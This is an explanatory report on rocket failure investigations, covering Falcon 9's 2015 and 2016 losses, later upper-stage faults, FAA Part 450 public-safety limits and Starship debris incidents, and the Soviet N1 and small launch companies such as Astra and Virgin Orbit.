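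Investigators therefore knew quickly which stage had failed, but not which part of it. SpaceX's *CRS-7 Investigation Update* (2015) describes thousands of hours spent matching data from more than 3,000 telemetry channels to the millisecond. According to Ars Technica, SpaceX also used acoustic triangulation, which locates a break by comparing when its sound reaches different sensors.

In the simplest case, two sensors sit a distance L apart on a straight piece of metal, and the break lies between them. If sound travels through the metal at speed c and reaches the nearer sensor t seconds before the other, the distance from the nearer sensor to the break is

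x = (L − ct) / 2

If two sensors are 4 metres apart and sound travels at 5,000 metres per second, a sound that arrives 0.2 milliseconds earlier at one sensor came from a break 1.5 metres from it. A timing error of 0.1 milliseconds shifts that estimate by 25 centimetres, and an error of a full millisecond makes it useless. A real tank needs more sensors because it is curved and full of liquid that carries sound more slowly than metal does.

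The data suggested that a strut inside the oxygen tank had failed. It held down a bottle of high-pressure helium, which the stage uses to keep its tanks pressurized as the propellant drains. The bottle is lighter than the liquid oxygen it displaces, so it pushes upward, and the push grows in proportion to acceleration. A bottle with 100 kilograms of lift on the launch pad would pull on its strut with 320 kilograms of force at 3.2 g, the acceleration at which the strut apparently failed.

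Helium readings helped to distinguish a burst bottle from a broken pipe. A burst bottle would have released its gas at once, but the flow stopped soon after the bottle broke free, and the helium pressure returned to normal. This suggests that a pipe broke and was then pinched shut. The second stage had not yet burned any propellant, so its tank had little empty space, and a small amount of helium was enough to burst the tank.

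SpaceX had no broken strut to examine. NASASpaceflight's *SpaceX Falcon 9 failure investigation focuses on COPV struts* (2015) mentions only the capsule's solar arrays and a landing leg as recognizable wreckage. Photographs taken before the stage was closed showed no visible flaw. Engineers therefore tested other struts of the same type, which were supposed to withstand 10,000 pounds of force (about 4.5 tonnes). Musk said that the weakest strut in the early tests broke at 6,000 pounds, and that the engineers found one that broke at 2,000 only after testing an "enormous number" (Via Satellite, 2015).

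### A bad part or a bad choice of part

SpaceX concluded that a material defect in the strut was the most probable cause. SpaceX had led the investigation, and NASA's representative on the team had no vote. NASA therefore set up its own review team, which built a separate timeline and checked the fault tree independently. That team closed every branch except the one for the second stage.

The NASA team then tested two rival explanations, both involving a leak into the insulating jacket of the pipe that carries liquid oxygen down through the warmer kerosene tank. A leak of either kerosene or oxygen could have let in enough heat to boil the oxygen in the pipe, which would have erupted like a geyser. Calculations ruled out a kerosene leak. An oxygen leak looked more plausible, so engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center built a model of the pipe, using liquid nitrogen in place of the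 oxygen and a water bath in place of the kerosene. They ran 15 combinations of leak and vent sizes. More heat got through than in the kerosene case, but not enough to start a geyser in under a second.

By the end, NASA could account for all but nine of 115 telemetry indications. It agreed with SpaceX that the strut had probably failed and released the bottle, which struck the top of the tank. But it disagreed about why the strut failed, and considered manufacturing damage, faulty installation, damage from other work on the stage, and a break elsewhere in the strut just as credible as a material defect.

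NASA also found that SpaceX had made a design error, regardless of which of these had happened. SpaceX had used an industrial-grade cast steel eye bolt, not an aerospace-grade one, where its failure could destroy the rocket. It had disregarded the manufacturer's recommended safety factor of four, which means loading a part to no more than a quarter of its strength. It had also not screened the parts adequately or tested them properly under the loads and cold of flight.

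The two accounts imply different repairs. If one bad batch of steel was to blame, SpaceX could change suppliers and test every strut before installing it, and it did both. If the design was at fault, SpaceX may have chosen other parts in the same way. NASA found a second example: SpaceX had overlooked the manufacturer's caution about using pre-stretched wire rope to support the oxygen pipe. The ropes did not cause the accident, but they make NASA's account more persuasive. Without the failed strut to examine, SpaceX also had little basis for ranking a material defect above the other possible causes.

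### AMOS-6, September 2016

On 1 September 2016 another Falcon 9 exploded on its pad at Cape Canaveral while being fuelled for a static fire, destroying the $200 million Israeli communications satellite AMOS-6, which was already on top. The time from the first abnormal reading to the loss of data was about a tenth as long as on CRS-7, but investigators had better evidence because cables still connected the rocket to the ground, cameras were close by, and most of the debris fell near the pad. Three weeks later, SpaceX (2016) reported that workers had photographed and labelled most of the debris and laid it out in a hangar.

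The helium system in the second stage's oxygen tank had failed again, but for a different reason. Each helium bottle has a thin aluminium liner that holds the gas, wrapped in carbon fibre that carries most of the load. The liners of the bottles recovered from the wreckage had buckled. In The Planetary Society's *SpaceX is ready to fly rockets again* (2017), an outside expert working only from public information suggested that the aluminium may have shrunk more than the carbon fibre in the cold and pulled away from it.

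SpaceX (2017) concluded that liquid oxygen had probably seeped through the wrapping into such a gap, where pressure inside the bottle trapped it. The helium was also cold enough to freeze the oxygen, which turns solid at minus 219 °C, making trapping and friction more likely. Fibres that broke or rubbed together could have started a fire, since carbon burns fiercely in oxygen. In SpaceX's tests, buckles alone did not burst bottles.

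To check this, SpaceX set up a test stand in Texas and loaded bottles under conditions like those on the pad. By late October, it could make a bottle fail just by controlling the temperature and pressure of the helium (SpaceX, 2016). NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote in its report for 2017 that SpaceX had also recreated a buckle and identified the conditions that trapped oxygen behind it. The investigators never settled on one cause, but they had several credible ones, all of which required oxygen between the liner and the wrapping.

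Every credible cause required trapped oxygen, so SpaceX could prevent them all without knowing which had occurred. It allowed for warmer helium and returned to an earlier loading procedure based on more than 700 successful bottle fillings. Falcon 9 returned to flight in January 2017, about four and a half months after the explosion, and its next 28 launches succeeded.

NASA wanted a more permanent fix before its astronauts flew on the rocket, so SpaceX redesigned the bottle to prevent buckles. It kept heavier spheres of Inconel, a nickel alloy, as a fallback. The safety panel was concerned that if SpaceX used these spheres only on NASA's missions, astronauts would fly on a version of the rocket that flew less often and had a shorter track record. The redesigned carbon-fibre bottle first flew on 15 November 2018, according to Main Engine Cut Off's *New COPVs in Liquid Oxygen, New Booster in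 Liquid Water* (2018), and NASA required seven launches with it before a crew could fly.

### Faults that earlier successes had hidden

The 2015 and 2016 losses each destroyed a customer's payload and halted launches for months, which no landing crash had done. SpaceX was not testing either rocket to failure.

Before CRS-7, Falcon 9 had flown 18 times without a failure of this kind. In comments reported by Digital Trends, Musk said that this success had probably made the company complacent. The record was also weaker evidence of reliability than it looked, because a long run of successes was quite likely even with some faulty struts in the supply. SpaceX put several hundred struts in each rocket. If each had 300 and one strut in 5,000 was dangerously weak, the chance that 18 rockets contained no weak strut would be about 34 percent. The chance of 18 successful flights would be higher still,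 because many weak struts would sit in places with light loads and do no harm.

The 700 earlier helium loadings had a different weakness, because SpaceX had since changed the procedure. They were evidence that the old way of filling the bottles was fairly safe, which is why returning to it made sense, but not that the new way was safe. Flying an unchanged design would eventually have revealed the weak struts, while the loading fault depended on temperatures and pressures that engineers could reproduce on a test stand.

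### Upper-stage faults since 2024

Falcon 9's second stage had four further problems between July 2024 and February 2026 (*4 upper-stage issues in 19 months*, Space.com, 2026). Three involved the deorbit burn, in which the stage fires its engine after releasing its payload to bring itself down in a chosen area of ocean.

| Date | Fault | Time to clearance for normal flights |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July 2024 | Oxygen leak left Starlink satellites in too low an orbit, and they fell back | 14 days |
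| 28 September 2024 | Faulty deorbit burn after a crew launch put the stage outside its target zone | 13 days |
| 1 February 2025 | No deorbit burn, and the stage fell uncontrolled 18 days later over western Europe | FAA required no investigation |
| 2 February 2026 | No deorbit burn, and the stage fell uncontrolled into the atmosphere over the Indian Ocean | 4 days |

Only the first of these cost SpaceX its payload. Davenport (2026) reports in *Launch Preview* that ice built up near the engine nozzle during the ascent, and the engine then failed on its second burn. SpaceX traced the failure to a leak from a cracked line leading to a pressure sensor that monitored the engine. It removed the line and relied on other sensors.

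The investigations were much shorter than those of 2015 and 2016, partly because less had gone wrong. In the three later cases, the stage had already delivered its payload and stayed intact after the fault, so engineers had more than a fraction of a second of data. SpaceX also launched more than 240 Falcon 9s during those 19 months, so it had many normal flights for comparison. A booster that burned and toppled after landing in March 2025 grounded the rocket for only a week (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX grounds its Falcon 9 rocket*).

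A quick clearance does not prove that engineers have removed the underlying weakness. In February 2026 the FAA accepted the engine's failure to ignite as the probable root cause, according to a statement quoted in *SpaceX's next astronaut launch for NASA is officially on for Feb. 13* (Wall, 2026). That describes what happened without explaining it. Global Science's *Falcon 9, risolti i problemi al motore dello stadio superiore* summarizes SpaceX's explanation that a gas bubble in a propellant transfer tube prevented ignition. The company thought the bubble might have resulted from its efforts to make the deorbit burn more reliable.

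## Keeping damage away from the public: launch licences, casualty limits and mishap investigations

The FAA let Falcon 9 fly again in February 2026 without a definite explanation of the engine fault. The agency licenses commercial launches to protect people not involved in them, so a rocket that fails often can still get a licence if its wreckage falls where nobody is. Part 450 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations has governed all American commercial launch licences since March 2026. It replaced four older rules and lets one licence cover several vehicle versions, flight paths and launch sites, according to the FAA (2026).

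### The limits

In these regulations, a casualty is a serious injury or a death. eCFR's *Organization and Definitions* defines expected casualties as the average number per flight if the operator repeated the flight many times.

eCFR's *Safety Requirements* limits expected casualties among the public as a whole to 1 in 10,000 per launch, and each person's chance of becoming a casualty to 1 in a million. The limits are somewhat higher for people who work at neighbouring launch sites. The same limits apply separately to a return from orbit, so a Starship that goes to orbit and comes back is allowed this much risk on launch and again on return.

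People in aircraft do not count towards the 1 in 10,000 limit. Instead, the operator has to keep aircraft out of enough airspace that the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft stays below 1 in a million.

The operator must also work out hazard areas, the regions of land, sea or air that must be surveyed, announced, controlled or evacuated. These areas must contain, with 97 percent probability, all dangerous debris from a normal flight, such as a stage that falls into the sea as planned. They must also cover any place where a possible failure would raise one person's risk above the limit.

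### Calculating expected casualties

The basic calculation multiplies three numbers for each way the rocket could fail and adds up the results:

E = P₁A₁D₁ + P₂A₂D₂ + …

P is the chance of that failure. A is the casualty area, the total ground around the falling pieces where a person would be seriously hurt. D is the number of people per square kilometre where the pieces land.

A hypothetical rocket fails on about 15 percent of its flights and scatters debris with a casualty area of one hectare, or 0.01 square kilometres.

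| Where the debris falls | Chance of failure | Casualty area (km²) | People per km² | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuated launch area | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Open sea with a few boats | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Inhabited island | 0.002 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.00041** |

The total is four times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the least likely failure. If the operator moves the flight path so that the debris would fall on a part of the island with only 2 people per square kilometre, the total drops to 0.00005, which meets the limit, although the rocket is just as likely to fail.

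The risk to any one person has a separate limit of 1 in a million. If the island in the table has 10,000 inhabitants spread evenly, each faces a risk of 4 in 100 million, far below that limit. The limit matters more for someone who lives alone near the launch pad. Real calculations also account for wind, people indoors, toxic gas and windows that a distant explosion could break.

A new rocket's chance of failure is hard to estimate. Until it has flown twice, the operator must use the record of other rockets developed in similar circumstances. After that, the rocket's own flights count, including its mishaps. Each lost Starship therefore raises the calculated risk of the next one, which can enlarge the area that must be closed.

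Test flights cannot confirm that the risk to the public is as low as calculated. None of Starship's first 15 flights caused a reported injury to the public, but at 95 percent confidence that record is consistent with a chance of injury as high as 18 percent per flight. Confirming a chance no higher than 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence would take about 30,000 flights without an injury. A company that finds engineering faults by flying therefore still has to establish public safety by analysis before it flies.

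### Ending a failing flight

In the example, a breakup over the crowded part of the island would cause 0.2 casualties on average. When a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average and the operator relies on ending the flight early, the FAA requires a flight termination system with a design reliability of 99.9 percent at 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating that reliability by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, so operators also rely on design and analysis.

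Before launch, the operator sets boundaries, and the system has to end the flight if the rocket crosses one. The boundaries have to allow for the delay before the system acts, which on Starship's first flight was about 40 seconds. Termination stops the rocket from carrying its propellant somewhere more dangerous, though it still leaves debris. The operator may not set boundaries that would make termination more dangerous to the public than letting the rocket fly on.

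A rocket that can no longer complete a useful mission also has to be stopped if flying on would add to the risk on the ground. The developer of a test vehicle might want it to keep flying to see how it fails, but the FAA does not count collecting data about a failure as a useful mission. SpaceX can therefore gather data from a failing rocket only while that adds no risk to people on the ground.

### What counts as a mishap

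The regulations list nine events that count as mishaps. Some involve harm or danger, such as a death, a serious injury, substantial damage to other people's property, or dangerous debris outside the hazard area. Others involve the operator's own conduct and equipment, such as a breakdown in its safety procedures, a malfunction in a safety-critical system, or the unplanned loss of a vehicle. Failing to complete a launch or reentry as planned is enough by itself, so a booster that crashes into the sea without harming anyone can lead to an investigation.

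After a mishap, the operator must notify the FAA within 24 hours, or immediately if anyone has died or been seriously injured. Within five days it must submit a written preliminary report that includes where dangerous debris landed. It must then investigate the root causes and take steps to prevent a recurrence before the next flight, unless the FAA approves otherwise.

Starship's Flight 12 launched on 22 May 2026, and its booster hit the sea hard. The FAA declared a mishap on 27 May, although it had no reports of injuries or damage to public property. According to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026), SpaceX would lead the investigation while the FAA oversaw every step and approved the final report and corrective actions. The FAA closed the investigation on 13 July, 52 days after the flight, and SpaceX tried to launch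 Flight 13 three days later. The investigation may have determined the timing of that attempt, but SpaceX was also changing the vehicle during those weeks.

When the company leads the investigation, the people who know the vehicle best do the work, but they also judge their own decisions. After the CRS-7 loss, it was NASA's separate review that identified SpaceX's design error.

The FAA can also let a rocket fly while an investigation is still open. It did so for Flights 8 and 9, according to the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Kelvin Coleman, who then ran the FAA's commercial space office, said the agency had first confirmed that safety-critical systems, such as the one that destroys a stray rocket, had worked on Flight 7. That is a much narrower check than whether the rocket will fail again, and Flight 8 did fail.

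Part 450 also has an exception for test-induced damage. An operator can tell the FAA in advance what damage a test might cause, along with the test's objectives, limits and risks. Damage that stays within that plan is not a mishap if it seriously injures nobody, harms no outside property and leaves no dangerous debris beyond the hazard area. The FAA applied this exception to Flight 9's booster, which SpaceX had deliberately sent on a harsh descent, and required an investigation only of the ship. Flight 12's booster also ended in the sea, but the FAA treated its poor performance as a mishap.

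### SN8 and the first full launch

SpaceX launched the SN8 prototype in December 2020 after the FAA had refused it a waiver to exceed the limit on public risk. The FAA was concerned that in certain winds and air temperatures, the shock wave from an explosion could travel farther than usual and break windows in nearby homes. SN8 exploded on landing and injured nobody, but that does not mean the risk was acceptable. The FAA suspended tests at Boca Chica that could affect the public until SpaceX had investigated its decision to launch and the agency had approved corrective actions. While waiting to fly SN9, Musk complained that the FAA's rules suited a handful of expendable launches a year from government sites and would keep humanity from ever reaching Mars. SN9 flew in February 2021.

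The exhaust from the first launch of the full Starship, in April 2023, dug up the concrete under the launch mount and threw pieces of it hundreds of metres. Musk said that test data had led SpaceX to expect the concrete to survive one launch. The US Fish and Wildlife Service reported debris across about 156 hectares, a fire of 1.4 hectares on state park land and concrete dust as far as 10 kilometres away. It found no dead wildlife on the land it manages. The evacuation kept people away from the flying concrete, but the dust drifted beyond the closed area.

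### Debris over the Caribbean

Starships launched from Texas passed over busy Caribbean air routes before they reached the open Atlantic. In 2022 the FAA predicted a "minor or minimal" effect on air traffic. When Flight 7's ship broke up on 16 January 2025, at least 11 aircraft were in the airspace that controllers then closed, and they took up to 15 minutes to leave. The closure lasted about 86 minutes. A flight from Madrid with 283 people aboard ran low on fuel while waiting, declared an emergency and crossed the zone at its own risk to land in Puerto Rico. Fragments fell across an area nearly the size of New Jersey and damaged a car in the Turks and Caicos Islands, but injured nobody.

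ProPublica's account shows two weaknesses in clearing airspace only after an explosion. Pilots get little warning, and diverting them creates other hazards, such as a shortage of fuel. Controllers also have to judge when the last pieces have landed. A SpaceX executive later said the debris took "hours" to come down, which would mean the zone reopened too early. After Flight 8, the airspace reopened in about 30 minutes based on information from the US Space Force, which later acknowledged it had relied on computer models and had not tracked the debris in real time.

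For Flight 9, the FAA closed airspace before launch along a corridor 1,600 nautical miles long and required SpaceX to launch outside peak travel hours. It estimated that the closure could affect 175 or more flights. Its reasons included an updated safety analysis and SpaceX's first reuse of a Super Heavy booster. After the vehicle failed, only one aircraft had to divert, and another waited for 24 minutes. The closure reduced the danger to passengers, but closing airspace in advance costs airlines money even when the rocket does not fail.

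After Flight 7, the Air Line Pilots Association, which represents more than 80,000 pilots, asked the FAA to suspend Starship tests until SpaceX had found and fixed the cause of the failure. It also objected that the FAA has to promote the space industry as well as regulate it. Aaron Boley of the University of British Columbia told ProPublica that as little as 300 grams of debris could destroy an airliner. The FAA replied that it limits the number of aircraft exposed, which makes a catastrophe "extremely improbable". Coleman said the risk had stayed within the regulations.

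Both sides could be right, because a flight can meet the limits and still drop debris near airliners. To check, outsiders would need to compare the predicted debris zone with where the pieces fell, and the FAA has not released that information. *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026) describes a heavily redacted report on Flight 7 that ProPublica obtained under freedom of information law. SpaceX gave the report to the FAA two weeks after the breakup. To count and track the pieces, the company used videos from cruise ships and a holiday resort, along with maps of where people had filmed them. The videos were a sensible source, but SpaceX's need for them suggests that its own tracking was incomplete.

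### The beach near Matamoros

Flight 15's booster diverted itself on 13 November 2026 and came down in the Gulf of Mexico about 20 kilometres from the launch site. Fragments began washing up on Bagdad Beach, near the Mexican city of Matamoros, on 17 November. By the next day, Mexican agencies had collected about 2 kilograms and cautioned that some might be from other flights, according to Jspace News' *Mexico collects possible Starship debris at Playa Bagdad* (2026). Conibio Global, a Mexican environmental group, had collected 15 kilograms, according to an AFP report in Al Bayan's *حطام «ستارشيب» يثير مخاوف بيئية على شواطئ المكسيك*.

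The group's president, Jesús Elías Ibarra, claimed that thousands and possibly millions of pieces had reached Mexico. He also published photographs of a dead turtle and a dead dolphin, but acknowledged that nobody had established why they died. SpaceX responded that its partners had found very little and that it was unclear whether any of it came from SpaceX's operations (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's Rocket Went Down in Flames*, 2026). The weights collected in the first days support neither the largest claims nor the idea that there was nothing to find. A few days later, Mexican authorities were still urging SpaceX to take responsibility (Corpi, *Mexico says SpaceX must take responsibility as suspected rocket debris washes ashore*, 2026).

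Juárez Noticias reported that Ibarra also said the booster had come down about a kilometre from people watching on the Mexican side. He was probably judging the distance by eye. If he was right, it would be more serious than the litter, because the casualty limits protect everyone who is not involved in a launch, including people in other countries.

The litter may not breach Part 450. The regulations define dangerous debris as objects that could seriously injure someone or disable a nationally important asset, and scraps of plastic drifting ashore days later would rarely qualify. Protection against such litter depends more on environmental law.

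### Delay, waivers and more launches

SpaceX's main complaint about regulation is the time it takes. In September 2024 the company said that its rocket for Flight 5 had been ready since early August, but that the FAA did not expect to decide on a licence until late November. It said the paperwork for a launch took longer than designing and building the rocket. The FAA answered that SpaceX had changed the vehicle and the flight plan, which required a new review. The agency issued the licence on 12 October, and Flight 5 flew the next day. The wait probably delayed SpaceX by about two months, and the redesign before Flight 12 delayed it for much longer.

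In July 2026 the FAA (2026) proposed waiving requirements under 13 laws for launch and reentry licences where those requirements are not needed to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. It took comments until 31 August and had received more than 10,000 by 7 August. *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026) reports that most of the laws are environmental and that the proposal follows an August 2025 executive order on speeding up launch approvals. The waivers would not in themselves change the casualty limits, because they concern other statutes.

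The FAA argues that current requirements cause "needless delays". *Flying* reports that environmental groups point to past damage, and that aviation safety advocates expect more debris and more disrupted flights. Separately, the *Launch Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee SpARC450 Recommendation Report*, from a committee advising the FAA on Part 450, recommends eliminating or lightening the safety analysis for disposal, in which an operator brings a used stage down from orbit. Falcon 9's failed deorbit burns are a reason for caution about this change.

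Starbase, SpaceX's Texas launch site, may host up to 25 Starship launches a year, up from five. If each affected 175 airline flights, as the FAA estimated for Flight 9, the total would be about 4,400 a year. Airspace closures could shrink as Starship becomes more reliable, because successful flights lower the calculated chance of failure. But the flight paths are also changing. Flight 15's ship returned to Texas over sparsely populated parts of northern Mexico and southern Texas, the first Starship reentry over inhabited land, according to Inquisitr's *SpaceX sends Starship into orbit but diverts its booster*. Before choosing between a tower catch and a landing at sea, SpaceX planned to inspect the heat shield with cameras on three of the satellites the ship had released.

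Musk expects two or more launches a week by the end of 2027, and SpaceX has told the FAA that it anticipates 10,000 a year eventually. The public safety limits apply to each flight, with no cap on the total risk per year. If every launch just met the limit, 25 a year would cause one casualty every 400 years on average, and 10,000 a year would cause one every year. If every ship also just met the limit when returning from orbit, the average would be two a year. At that rate, a risk that is negligible for one launch would add up to regular deaths or serious injuries, though actual risks may be well below the limits.

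## The Soviet N1 and the small rocket companies that did not reach reliability

Regulators restrict where a rocket may fail, and the number of failures a developer can absorb depends on its money and spare vehicles. The N1, the Soviet Union's Moon rocket, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972 and never flew again. Three American companies with small rockets, Astra, Virgin Orbit and ABL, made their last launches in 2022 and 2023. SpaceX nearly had to stop launching too, while it was flying its first rocket, the Falcon 1.

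### Thirty engines and no test stand

The N1 stood 105 metres tall and weighed about 2,750 tonnes. Its first stage had 30 engines, each with less than a quarter of the thrust of an F-1. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, had fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of rocket engines, who favoured storable but poisonous propellants. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau built aircraft engines. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, reports that journalists, historians and participants repeatedly cited this quarrel to explain the N1's failure. He adds that managerial gridlock, limited technology and economic shortages had hampered the project from the start.

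If each engine works 99 percent of the time, all 30 work on only 74 percent of launches, so the N1 had to be able to keep flying after losing an engine. An onboard system called KORD monitored pressures, temperature and pump speed in each engine. When it detected a failing engine, it shut that engine down, and the control system stopped the opposite engine to keep the thrust balanced.

Nobody ever fired the N1's whole first stage on the ground. Boris Chertok, Korolev's deputy for control systems, describes the dispute over this in his memoir, *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011). Leonid Voskresensky, who ran testing, demanded a test stand for every stage, but Korolev wanted to avoid the expense and agreed to remove the first-stage stand from the government's plan. The stage was too big to transport, so workers assembled it at the launch site, and the stand would have had to be there too.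 Engineers could have converted one of the two launch pads into a stand, but that would also have taken time and money. Chertok admits that the cost estimates sent to the party leadership were already too low.

Engineers also could not test-fire an engine and then fly it, because the valves on Kuznetsov's NK-15 were worked by small explosive charges that could be used only once. According to Sergei Khrushchev, a rocket engineer and the son of the Soviet leader, the factory fired two engines from each batch of six and released the other four if both worked. This could catch a fault that the whole batch shared, but if only one engine in six was bad, the factory had a one in three chance of firing it.

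Soviet engineers did break parts of the structure on purpose. In tests that began in 1967, the 14-metre-wide ring that carried the first stage's main loads failed too early, and engineers needed ten rounds of loading and modification to get a satisfactory result. The factory could not wait that long, so managers decided to fly the first one or two rockets under reduced loads, without all the reinforcements.

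### Four launches

The first N1 lifted off at 12:18 on 21 February 1969. The charges that opened the engine valves had sent a voltage spike through the wiring, which KORD registered as a pump spinning too fast. KORD shut down engine 12, and the control system stopped engine 24, on the opposite side. The other 28 engines kept the rocket climbing, but within 25 seconds vibration had broken two thin tubes leading to pressure sensors. Gas at 340 °C escaped from one and kerosene from the other, and the mixture caught fire. At 68 seconds the fire burned through cable insulation, stray current reached KORD's sensor wires, and all 28 engines shut down almost at once. The rocket crashed 52 kilometres from the pad.

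Investigators had worked out most of this by early March. They reproduced the false signal on the ground with real cables, so the same test before launch might have prevented it. For the next rocket, they separated the cable bundles, wrapped the engines in asbestos and stopped KORD from acting on the channel that had triggered the mass shutdown. Chertok blamed the decision to save money by not building a first-stage test stand. He was responsible for KORD and so had a motive to blame something else, but he also called himself the main culprit. A full-length firing on a stand would probably have broken the same tubes, which supports his view.

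The second N1 launch, at 23:18 Moscow time on 3 July 1969, wrecked its pad. Engine 8 exploded a quarter of a second before the rocket left the ground. The rocket rose about 200 metres, and after 12 seconds only one engine was still running, which tipped it over. It fell back 23 seconds into the flight, and some 2,500 tonnes of propellant burned. Air & Space Magazine puts the blast at about 250 tons of TNT. It broke windows 6 kilometres away but injured nobody, because site commanders had moved people to safety. An American spy satellite photographed the damage that August, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Soviet government did not mention the loss publicly. Vladimir Barmin, who had built the pad, expected repairs to take at least a year.

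Investigators agreed that the explosion started in the oxygen pump of engine 8 but disagreed about the cause. Kuznetsov's team blamed a loose metal part, probably the steel diaphragm of a pressure sensor, but experiments were inconclusive. An engine specialist named Raykov suspected that the pump's rotor had shifted and struck its casing, which would start a fire in liquid oxygen. He told only Vasily Mishin, who had succeeded Korolev. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* instead attributes the explosion to a bolt that a technician had overlooked.

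If a loose part had destroyed the pump, a filter could prevent another failure, but if the pump could explode by itself, the engines were unfit to fly. Engineers prepared for both possibilities by putting filters ahead of the pumps and widening the pumps' internal clearances. They also added a nitrogen purge and a fire-extinguishing system, much as SpaceX later did on Starship. To protect the pad, they blocked engine shutdown for the first 50 seconds and changed the steering so that a rocket without electrical power would fly out over the steppe.

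Marshal Nikolai Krylov, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wrote to the responsible minister that the testing method was wrong for the N1. Missile developers normally used up 20 to 60 vehicles in flight tests, which was impossible with a rocket this size. Krylov wanted reusable engines and stages that engineers could fire on the ground and then fly without taking them apart. The Soviet record fits his argument. The R-7, the country's first intercontinental missile, failed on its first two flights in 1957 and succeeded on the third, 98 days after the first, while the N1's third flight came more than two years after its first.

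On that third launch, on 27 June 1971, the engine exhaust created a swirling flow at the base that rolled the rocket harder than its steering nozzles could counter. The structure began to break up after about 48 seconds. KORD had already signaled a shutdown, but the new block, added after the 1969 failures, worked as intended and kept the engines running until the rocket was clear of the pads. For the next flight, engineers added small steering engines to control the roll. A test stand might not have exposed this fault, because it holds the stage still and changes the flow of air around the exhaust.

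The last N1 flew on 23 November 1972 and performed well for about 90 seconds. The six inner engines then shut down as planned, to limit the load on the structure. The abrupt shutdown sent a pressure surge through the propellant pipes, like the bang in household plumbing when a tap is shut too fast. A fire broke out, engine 4 exploded, and the rocket broke up at 107 seconds, shortly before the second stage was due to take over. The rocket's designers and the engine builders again disagreed about whose hardware had failed first.

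A firing of the complete stage would probably have reproduced the vibration damage of the first flight and the pressure surge of the fourth. It might also have set off the pump explosion, which would have destroyed the test stand. Because no N1 reached stage separation, the engineers got no flight data on the second stage's engines from the four launches.

### Why the programme ended with better engines ready

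In 1969 some of Chertok's colleagues said that reusable engines were feasible, but not before 1972. Kuznetsov developed one, the NK-33, whose valves could open and close repeatedly, so each engine could run on a stand before it flew. By 1974 workers had made good progress on two more rockets, and Mishin hoped to launch one that year.

In May 1974 the Soviet leadership replaced Mishin with Glushko, who halted the N1. Glushko had never trusted Kuznetsov's engines. After the 1969 explosion he had told Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of the industry, that he did not believe in an evil spirit that threw objects into pumps. The N1 had also lost its purpose, since it could only have repeated the American Moon landings, which had begun in 1969 and ended in December 1972.

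No one knows whether the fifth rocket would have worked, and the later history of its engines is mixed. Kuznetsov put the NK-33s into storage, and decades later the American company Aerojet bought dozens of them. Rebuilt versions powered the Antares rocket on four successful flights in 2013 and 2014. On the fifth flight, in October 2014, one exploded about 15 seconds after liftoff. NASA's review team concluded that parts had rubbed together inside the oxygen pump, but it could not decide whether a weak design, debris or a manufacturing defect was responsible, which was nearly the same disagreement as in 1969. The engines were about 40 years old by then, so the failure is only weak evidence of how they would have performed in 1974.

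### Astra, Virgin Orbit and ABL

Losing a small rocket costs far less than losing an N1. The table compares the three companies that stopped with Firefly, which kept flying after failures, and with the two usual success stories. A full success means the rocket completed its whole planned mission.

| Rocket | Launches | Full successes | What failed in flight | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
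| Astra Rocket 3 | 7, 2020–22 | 2 | Steering, propellant mixture, leak at liftoff, fairing, upper-stage engine | Retired; successor planned for 2027 |
| Virgin Orbit LauncherOne | 6, 2020–23 | 4 | Oxygen line, fuel filter | Company bankrupt in 2023 |
| ABL RS1 | 1, 2023 | 0 | Fire in the engine bay | Company left the launch business |
| Firefly Alpha | 7, 2021–26 | 3 | First-stage engine, two upper-stage shortfalls, stage separation | Next flight planned for 2027 |
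| SpaceX Falcon 1 | 5, 2006–09 | 2 | Fuel leak, sloshing propellant, collision between stages | Retired in 2009 |
| Rocket Lab Electron | 79 by end of 2025 | 75 | Ground equipment once, upper stage three times | In regular service |

Astra, based in California, came closest to textbook rapid iteration. It built simple rockets and flew them on average every three and a half months. The first, in September 2020, drifted off course. The second reached space that December but ran out of fuel just short of orbital speed because it had mixed its propellants in the wrong proportion. In August 2021, propellant leaking from the connection to the ground equipment caught fire and shut down one of the five engines. The rocket slid sideways off the pad before it climbed, and safety officers later ended the flight. Astra reached orbit in November 2021. On the next flight, an error in a wiring drawing kept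 the fairing from opening. Astra succeeded again in March 2022. That June, a blocked injector caused the wall of the upper-stage engine to burn through, and two NASA storm-tracking satellites were lost.

Astra then dropped the rocket for a larger one, Rocket 4, and gave up much of what it had learned. The old design drove its pumps with batteries, which became too heavy as thrust increased, according to *Astra Space обещает доставку на орбиту по $1000 за килограмм* (2026). In Rocket 4, gas from the combustion chamber drives the pump. Astra has not launched since June 2022, but its chief executive, Chris Kemp, promises a price of about $1,000 a kilogram, around a thirtieth of what he says the market charges, and wants to build hundreds of expendable rockets a year.

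Astra has survived by selling satellite engines. It went private in 2024. In January 2026, it forecast revenue of $45 million for 2025 and a first flight of Rocket 4 in 2026. By August it was seeking $250 million, according to The American Bazaar's *Astra Space seeks $250 million to revive its launch programs* (2026). By September it had postponed the flight to early 2027.

Virgin Orbit dropped its LauncherOne rocket from under the wing of a Boeing 747. The first flight, in May 2020, failed seconds after ignition when a high-pressure oxygen line broke. The next four succeeded. The sixth, from Cornwall, England, in January 2023, lost nine satellites when a filter came loose in the second stage's fuel line and the engine overheated. The company soon identified the filter as the cause and was preparing its next rocket, but it filed for bankruptcy that April. Its engineers had largely solved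 their technical problems, but six launches in 32 months brought in far too little to pay several hundred employees, and Richard Branson's Virgin Group had already invested about $1 billion. Rocket Lab, a competitor, bought the factory.

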